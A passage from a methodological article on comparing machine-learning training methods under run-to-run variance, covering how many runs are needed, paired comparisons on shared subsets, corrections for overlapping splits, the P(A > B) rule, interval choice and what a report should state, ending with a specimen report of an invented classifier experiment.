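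The same effect distorts comparisons between methods when one gets more attempts. Suppose a researcher tries k variants of a new method and compares the best score with one run of an equally good baseline. All k + 1 scores are equally likely to be the highest, so the new method wins with probability k/(k + 1), which is 83% for five variants and 91% for ten.

Yu and colleagues trained several variants of ReScraper at the middle model size, 1.4 billion parameters, and picked the one with the highest score, 0.2735. The others scored 0.2542 to 0.2660. They then compared that highest score with the strongest rival's 0.2615. If the spread at this size were the same as at 400 million parameters, the best of five equally good variants would be about 0.004 above their average by luck alone, a third of the lead over the rival. The five-seed comparison at 400 million parameters is safer, because those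 runs played no part in the choice. But it used the same 22 tasks, so any variant that happened to suit those particular questions would keep that advantage.

### When single runs are good enough

Repeating every run can take too much compute. One training run for Yu and colleagues took 26 GPU-hours at 400 million parameters, 240 at 1.4 billion and 740 at 2.8 billion. Running all eight collections with five seeds at the largest size would have taken 29,600 GPU-hours, about twice the 14,643 used by their whole project. They measured the spread only at the smallest size, which is a sensible compromise but leaves the spread at the larger sizes unknown.

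One run per method is enough when the gap between the scores is large compared with the variation between runs. Yu and colleagues switched off ReScraper's operations one at a time and trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on each result. Without the removal of menus and other clutter, the score fell from 0.273 to 0.228. If the standard deviation were the same as for the smaller models, this would be a fall of about 12 standard deviations. Even if the standard deviation were three times as large, the chance of single runs putting the two methods in the wrong order would be 0.2%. Without the editing of individual lines, the score fell only to 0.267. If the true gap were that small, the chance of the wrong order would be 11% even with the smaller models' standard deviation, so confirming that editing helps would take more runs.

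Mistakes also cost less than the wrong-order probability suggests if the only aim is to pick a method and use it. Single runs are most likely to mislead when the methods are nearly equal, and then the wrong choice loses little. The average loss is the gap times the chance of the wrong order:

average loss = g × Φ(−g/(s√2))

Choosing between two methods by single runs loses at most 0.24s on average, and the loss is largest when the gap between the methods is just over one standard deviation. For word2vec at 10 million lines, the average loss is at most 0.19 percentage points. An engineer could reasonably accept that and use the computing time elsewhere. A paper claiming that one method is better needs stronger evidence, because other researchers may build on the claim.

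Single runs can together provide evidence that one method is better if they cover many different settings. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* mostly used one run per setting, because the experiments with 3-billion-parameter models alone took about 1.07 trillion training tokens. The bracket warm-up raised the ten-task average in 11 of 12 combinations of model size and training data. If the warm-up had no effect and the settings were independent, 11 or more gains would occur 0.3% of the time. It raised the BLiMP score in nine of the 12 combinations, and nine or more gains would occur 7% of the time under the same assumptions. This supports a general benefit on the ten tasks, but no setting has enough runs to show whether the warm-up helps in that particular setting.

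In a similar case from the Greek study, six models trained only on examples with written-out reasoning averaged 73.6%, while nine that were then trained further on a mix including ordinary conversations averaged 66.7%. Reasoning alone scored higher in 52 of the 54 possible pairs, so picking one run of each kind at random would have given the wrong order 4% of the time. The runs also used different versions of the training data, which may account for some of the gap. On a different base model, with one run per recipe, reasoning alone scored lower, at 62.5% against 68.1%. Without repeat runs, it's impossible to tell whether the recipe really works differently on that model.

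Agreement in the size of an effect is more informative than agreement in its direction. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared Muon, a widely used optimizer, with sphere optimization, which keeps the direction of each row of a network's weights separate from its length. In six settings, with models from 360 million to 3.1 billion parameters, sphere optimization brought the loss 0.011 to 0.016 lower than Muon did. Hu and colleagues averaged over seeds, but the pattern would be persuasive even without repeats, because the six gaps have a mean of 0.013 and a standard deviation of only 0.0017, and that spread already includes random variation between runs as well as any real differences between settings.

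Getting the same result in several settings does not rule out an error that all the settings share. ReScraper beat UltraX at all three model sizes, by 0.014, 0.012 and 0.012, so an unlucky training seed is an unlikely explanation. But the models at every size were trained on the same two cleaned collections and tested on the same 22 tasks. If ReScraper's collection happened to suit those tasks, all three gaps would be too large, and training a fourth size on the same text would not reveal the problem.

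## How should a comparison be run and reported?

When the gap between two methods may be no larger than the spread of their scores, each method needs several runs. The number of runs needed depends on the smallest gap that would matter, so it helps to choose that gap before training.

### How many runs?

Suppose both methods' scores have standard deviation s, each method gets R independent runs, and the true gap between their means is g. The difference between the two averages has variance s²/R + s²/R, so its standard error is s√(2/R). A test at the 5% level detects a difference when the observed gap is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For this to happen 80% of the time (a *power* of 80%), the true gap must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in all. Setting g = 2.80 × s√(2/R) and solving for R gives the number of runs per method:

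R = 15.7 × s²/g²

The 2015 word2vec accuracies had a variance of 2.62 at 1 million lines, so detecting a one-point gap would take 42 runs per method. At 10 million lines the variance was 0.61, and 10 runs per method would be enough. Detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many runs.

The formula slightly underestimates the number of runs needed because s is an estimate. A t-test allows for this and needs about one more run per method. With five runs per method, a t-test has 80% power only for gaps of at least 2.0 standard deviations, and with three runs, only for gaps of at least 3.1. Testing several methods against a baseline also takes more runs. With five comparisons, a common precaution is to test each at the 1% level, which raises the formula's constant from 15.7 to 23.4.

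The value of s usually comes from a few pilot runs, which can give a poor estimate. Goto wanted a 95% interval no wider than 0.031 for the mean F1 score (a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms). The spread in three pilot runs implied that 19 models would be enough, but the pilot had underestimated the spread, and the interval from 19 models ran from 0.626 to 0.678, a width of 0.052. The standard deviation across all of Goto's models with the same algorithm and tuning was 0.052, and at that value the target width requires about 44 runs.

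Ten pilot runs give a much better estimate of s than three, but the estimate is still imprecise. To be 90% sure of having enough runs after a pilot of ten, researchers would need to multiply the planned number by 2.2. They can also update s during the experiment and add runs if the spread is larger than expected. But checking the gap repeatedly and stopping as soon as it becomes significant raises the false positive rate. With five evenly spaced checks at the 5% level, two equally good methods will appear to differ about 14% of the time.

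### What should change from run to run?

Bouthillier and colleagues measured how precisely different ways of repeating a training run estimate a method's expected performance. In their ideal procedure, every run includes a new search for good training settings, and 100 runs took 1,070 hours. Searching once and reusing the settings cut this to 21 hours.

Averaging 100 of the lower-compute runs was at best as precise as averaging two ideal runs when only the initial weights changed between runs. When everything except the settings changed, it was as precise as averaging 2 to 100 ideal runs, depending on the task. Changing more sources of variation takes no extra compute, so a comparison of methods should normally use a new subset and a new seed for every run. The extra runs in the subsets-by-seeds design are worthwhile only when the aim is to find out where the variance comes from.

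### Training both methods on the same subsets

In a paired comparison, both methods train on the same subsets, and the researcher subtracts their scores subset by subset. An unusually good subset tends to raise both scores, so much of its effect cancels. If ρ is the correlation between the two methods' scores, the difference has variance 2s²(1 − ρ), and the number of pairs needed is

R = 15.7 × (1 − ρ) × s²/g²

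For a one-point gap in word2vec accuracy, this gives:

| Correlation between methods | Pairs at 1 million lines | Pairs at 10 million lines |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 29 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 21 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 2 |

A paired t-test needs at least two more pairs than these figures.

Seed variance limits how high the correlation can be. If both methods respond identically to the subsets but their seeds act independently, the correlation is the subset variance divided by the total variance. With the rough estimate of 0.39 for word2vec's seed variance, the correlation would be at most 0.85 for 1 million lines and 0.36 for 10 million. At either size, the difference between the two methods' scores would then vary only with the seeds, and detecting a one-point gap would take at least seven pairs. Averaging several seeds on each subset would reduce this remaining variance.

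Using the same seed for both methods can help if it gives them the same order of examples. It does little for the initial weights when the networks have different structures. Bouthillier and colleagues say that pairing does no harm in such cases and recommend it when in doubt. (Their appendix overstates the benefit, because it gets the spread of an unpaired difference by adding the two standard deviations instead of the variances.)

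With very few runs, pairing has a small drawback. Five pairs give only four degrees of freedom for estimating the spread, compared with eight for two separate groups of five, so the paired interval is typically narrower only if the correlation is above about 0.31. With 20 pairs, a correlation of 0.07 is enough.

Pairing works for test questions too, since two models tend to find the same questions hard. Miller gives a formula for the number of independent questions needed to compare two finished models:

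m = 7.85 × ω²/g²

where ω² is the variance of the difference between the models' scores on a single question. In Miller's example, each model's question scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a variance of 1/12, and the correlation is 0.5. Miller gives ω² as 1/9 and concludes that detecting a three-point gap takes 969 questions. But ω² should be 1/12 + 1/12 − 2 × 0.5 × 1/12 = 1/12, which lowers the number to 727. More training runs cannot make up for too few questions, so both numbers need planning.

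### When subsets come from the same pool

All subsets drawn from one pool share its peculiarities, no matter how many are drawn. If a pool of film reviews contains few sarcastic ones, a method that needs many examples to learn sarcasm will do badly whichever subset it is trained on.

For a claim about the pool, the runs are independent and the standard error s/√R is correct. For a claim about new data, the scores are correlated. The finite-pool argument shows how much this matters when a score behaves like an average over the n training examples. If single examples have variance S², the mean of a pool of N examples has variance S²/N, and every subset inherits the pool's deviation. The spread between subsets, s², estimates (S²/n)(1 − n/N). Dividing the first quantity by the second gives n/(N − n), so the average over R subsets has variance

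s² × [1/R + n/(N − n)]

Only the first term falls as R grows. For the 100 subsets of 5 million lines, the second term is 5/120, or 0.042, and including it raises the standard error from 0.10 to 0.23 percentage points. This assumes that the lines are independent and account for all of the spread. If the seed accounts for some of it, the increase is smaller. When each subset is 70% of the pool, the second term is 2.33, so the standard error cannot fall below 1.5 times the standard deviation of a single run.

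Cutting a large pool into separate subsets is a simple way to avoid overlap. The 2015 corpus could have supplied 25 such subsets of 5 million lines each. Under the same assumptions, their average score would have had a standard error of 0.21 points for new data, slightly lower than with 100 overlapping subsets, and would have required a quarter as many training runs.

Repeated splits of a small dataset into training and test examples also give correlated scores. Nadeau and Bengio (1999), in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, proposed a correction for this case. It uses the approximation mentioned earlier, that the correlation between two scores equals the fraction of the data used for testing, which would be exact if a score depended only on the test examples. With n_train training examples and n_test test examples in each split, the corrected variance is

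Var(average) ≈ s² × (1/R + n_test/n_train)

Suppose 1,000 examples are split ten times into 800 for training and 200 for testing. Method A beats method B by 1.2 points on average, and the ten differences have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The usual standard error is 1.5/√10 = 0.47, and the 95% t interval runs from 0.1 to 2.3, so A appears to be better. The corrected standard error is 1.5 × √(0.1 + 0.25) = 0.89, and the interval runs from −0.8 to 3.2. With 100 splits, the usual standard error would fall to 0.15, but the corrected one would fall only to 0.76.

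In the conference version of the paper, Nadeau and Bengio simulated the test with and without the correction. They drew 500 datasets of 300 examples each from a collection of 20,000 examples of letters, and used them to compare a decision tree with a nearest-neighbour classifier at the 10% significance level. The uncorrected test on repeated splits rejected true null hypotheses far more than 10% of the time, while the corrected test stayed close to 10%. Using more than 15 splits added little power.

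The correction is still an approximation that works best when a method's predictions hardly change from one training set to the next. Otherwise, it can make the interval too wide or too narrow. Nadeau and Bengio also proposed a more conservative method, which divides the dataset into two halves, repeats the whole splitting procedure within each, and estimates the variance as half the squared difference between the two averages. Repeating this for five to ten random divisions makes the estimate more stable. The method usually overestimates the variance, because models trained on less data tend to vary more, and it takes five to ten times as much computation.

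Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, proved that no estimator of the variance of a K-fold cross-validation score is correct on average for every distribution of the data. Nadeau and Bengio had proved a similar result for repeated random splits. This is because luck that affects all the scores from one dataset equally looks exactly like a different true mean. Telling them apart requires either an assumption, such as the one behind the correction, or more independent data.

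### How often does A beat B?

Averages are not the only basis for a decision. Bouthillier and colleagues recommend estimating P(A > B), the probability that A scores higher than B in a single pair of runs:

1. Train both methods on R random splits, and pair their scores.
2. Compute the share of pairs in which A wins.
3. Resample the pairs with replacement to get a 95% interval for this share.
4. Conclude that A is better if the lower limit is above 0.5 and the upper limit is above 0.75.

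The lower limit is used to exclude differences that could be due to chance, and the upper limit to exclude those too small to matter. Bouthillier and colleagues chose 0.75 because it separated noise from typical published improvements on their five tasks. For independent, normally distributed scores, 0.75 corresponds to a gap of 0.95 standard deviations.

They recommend at least 29 runs of each method, using a formula meant to keep both false positives and false negatives at 5%:

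R ≥ [3.29/(√6 × (P − 0.5))]²

where P is the probability to be detected. For P = 0.75 this gives 29, but for 0.6 it gives 181 and for 0.55 it gives 722.

However, the formula is for the Mann-Whitney test, which compares every run of A with every run of B, or 841 pairs for 29 runs each. The rule counts only the 29 matched pairs, so it uses less information. The lower limit is above 0.5 only if A wins at least 20 of them. If A's true win rate is 75%, it will win that many in 83% of experiments, so the false negative rate is 17% instead of 5%. About 46 pairs would bring it close to 5%.

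The condition on the upper limit is also easy to meet. With 20 wins out of 29, the estimate is 0.69 and the interval is 0.52 to 0.86, so A counts as better under the rule even though the estimate is below 0.75.

Bouthillier and colleagues simulated how often different rules go wrong, with these approximate results:

| Rule | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|
| One run each, with a minimum gap | 10% | 75% |
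| Average of 50 runs each, with the same minimum gap | below 5% | 90% |
| P(A > B) from 50 pairs | 5% | 30% |

The figures for P(A > B) hold even when each method's settings come from a single search, and the ideal procedure does better.

Comparing averages did poorly in the simulation because it required a minimum gap of 2.0 standard deviations, chosen to match typical published improvements. That is about twice the gap at which the simulation starts to count a missed improvement as an error. Bouthillier and colleagues identify the threshold as the main problem and note that a t-test sets it from the variance and the number of runs. With 50 independent runs per method and normal scores, a t-test would miss a gap of 0.95 standard deviations less than 1% of the time. The simulation is a good argument against fixed thresholds, but it doesn't show that P(A > B) is better than a t-test.

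P(A > B) also depends on how the runs are paired. Suppose A's mean is one point higher than B's and both methods have the 1-million-line standard deviation of 1.62. With unpaired runs, A wins 67% of the time (one minus the wrong-order probability), which is below the threshold. If the methods share subsets and their scores have a correlation of 0.8, A wins 84% of the time. Because the pairing alone can change the result this much, anyone reporting P(A > B) should state what the two runs in each pair had in common.

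### Which interval to use

A t interval is the natural choice for estimating how much better A is on average. For R paired runs, it is the mean difference plus or minus t × s_d/√R, where s_d is the standard deviation of the differences and t depends on R (2.26 for a 95% interval with ten pairs). It works well if the differences are roughly normal or there are many of them. For overlapping splits of one dataset, the corrected standard error replaces s_d/√R.

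If there are dozens of differences and they are clearly skewed, a bootstrap interval, computed by resampling the pairs, is a good alternative to the t interval. With five pairs, the bootstrap interval is typically about 37% narrower than the t interval, so it understates the uncertainty.

P(A > B) suits someone who will train each method once and wants to know which is likely to score higher, but it ignores the size of the wins and losses. In the earlier example, 5% of one method's runs fail and lose about 30 points. The reliable method's mean is 1.5 points higher, but it wins only about 52.5% of independent pairs, so the rule would treat the two as practically equal.

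Anyone worried about such failures should compare low quantiles, which can rank methods differently from the mean. A 95% chance that at least one run scores below the true quantile requires 59 runs for the 5% quantile and 119 for the 2.5% quantile. With fewer runs, reporting the worst score and the number of failures is more honest than reporting an estimated quantile.

When scores for individual test items are available and several settings vary, a linear mixed-effects model can use all the scores together. Hagmann and colleagues fit two such models, one that gives both methods the same mean score and one that lets the means differ. Both models allow some test sentences to be harder than others. A likelihood-ratio test then checks whether letting the means differ improves the fit by more than chance would. An extra term can show whether a method's advantage depends on a property of the input,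 such as its readability.

One of their results shows why a report should give the size of a difference along with its p-value. They compared a method for summarizing news articles with its baseline, using a score based on word overlap with a reference summary. The new method scored 44.41 and the baseline 44.09, with p < 0.0001, but the difference was only a tenth of a standard deviation of the scores. The test compared the best model of each kind on many articles, so the low p-value does not mean that the new method would still score higher after retraining.

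### When only one large run is affordable

There is often too little compute to repeat the largest run. Repeating only the baseline is the partial remedy that needs the least. If the baseline has R runs and the new method has one, the difference between the new score and the baseline's average has a standard deviation of s√(1 + 1/R), where s is the standard deviation of the baseline's scores. For significance at the 5% level, the new score must be at least 3.0 baseline standard deviations from the average with five baseline runs, or 2.4 with ten. This assumes that the new method's scores are normal and vary as much as the baseline's.

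If even that costs too much, the repeats can use smaller subsets. But it is risky to assume that the variance is proportional to 1/n and scale the result up. The seed or the test set can slow the decline, and the spread can even rise with subset size. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.9 points at 1,000 examples, and single runs at 100,000 examples differ by 0.5 points. The conclusion depends almost entirely on the variance exponent:

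| Variance exponent | Standard deviation at 100,000 examples | Chance of the wrong order if the true gap is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | below 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 11% |
| 0 | 0.90 | 35% |

Measuring the spread at three or more sizes narrows the range of plausible exponents, though any extrapolation assumes that the trend continues. It is safest to report the spread at each measured size and say that the spread at the largest size is unknown. If the large runs differ by much more than the largest spread at any smaller size, the comparison is still fairly convincing. Otherwise, the large runs support only a claim about those two trained models, with an error bar for the test questions, and any claim about the methods must rest on the smaller sizes.

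### What to report

A reader needs enough information to tell what the error bars cover and to redo the analysis. A report should state:

- the subset size n, the pool size N, and whether the subsets can overlap or contain repeated examples
- what changed between runs (subset, seed, test questions, training settings) and what stayed fixed
- the number of runs R for each method, the reason for choosing it, and any failed runs
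- the number of test questions, and the number of independent groups if some questions are related
- each method's mean and standard deviation, with the standard error under its own label
- the mean paired difference, its standard deviation and interval, and the correlation between the methods
- how many variants of each method the researcher tried before the final comparison
- every individual score, labelled by subset and seed.

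Miller recommends a table that gives the difference between two models on each benchmark with its standard error, 95% interval and correlation. The same format works for training runs. Including the individual scores lets readers compute the statistics they need, such as quantiles and P(A > B). Failed runs should stay in the main results, since a method that sometimes fails is worse than one that does not. If a failure had a cause unrelated to the method, such as a hardware fault, the report can add a second set of results that excludes that run.

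An interval based on retraining does not include the uncertainty from the choice of test questions. To estimate that uncertainty, one can average each question's difference between the methods over all runs, then compute the standard error across questions. The combined standard error is the square root of the sum of the squares of this standard error and the one from retraining. It is slightly too large because both include some of the same noise.

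### A specimen report

Here is a short report of an invented experiment that compares two ways of training a text classifier.

> The experimenters trained methods A and B once on each of ten random subsets of n = 2,000 sentences, drawn from a pool of N = 50,000. No subset contained a sentence twice, but subsets could overlap. Both methods used the same seed for a given subset, with a new seed for each subset. The training settings and the test set of 4,000 independent sentences stayed fixed. The experimenters chose the number of runs before training began and tried no other variants of either method. No runs failed.

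Accuracy on each subset, in per cent, with differences in percentage points:

| Subset and seed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82.6 | 79.9 | 83.3 | 82.1 | 80.0 | 81.6 | 81.6 | 82.6 | 81.2 | 82.1 |
| B | 81.2 | 79.6 | 82.4 | 80.5 | 78.9 | 81.8 | 80.1 | 82.0 | 79.3 | 81.2 |
| A − B | 1.4 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 1.1 | −0.2 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 1.9 | 0.9 |

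| | Mean | Standard deviation of one run | Standard error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 81.7 | 1.10 | 0.35 |
| B | 80.7 | 1.21 | 0.38 |
| A − B | 1.0 | 0.64 | 0.20 |

> A scored 1.0 point higher than B on average (95% paired t interval 0.5 to 1.5) and won on nine of the ten subsets. The correlation between the methods' scores was 0.85. Without pairing, the interval would be −0.1 to 2.1. The paired interval applies to new seeds and new subsets of the same pool, with the same test sentences. For a new pool, the standard error would be about 0.24 instead of 0.20. The standard error across test sentences was 0.30, and combining it with the 0.20 from retraining gives an interval of 0.3 to 1.7 for new test sentences. The experiment did not measure the gap or the spread at any other subset size.
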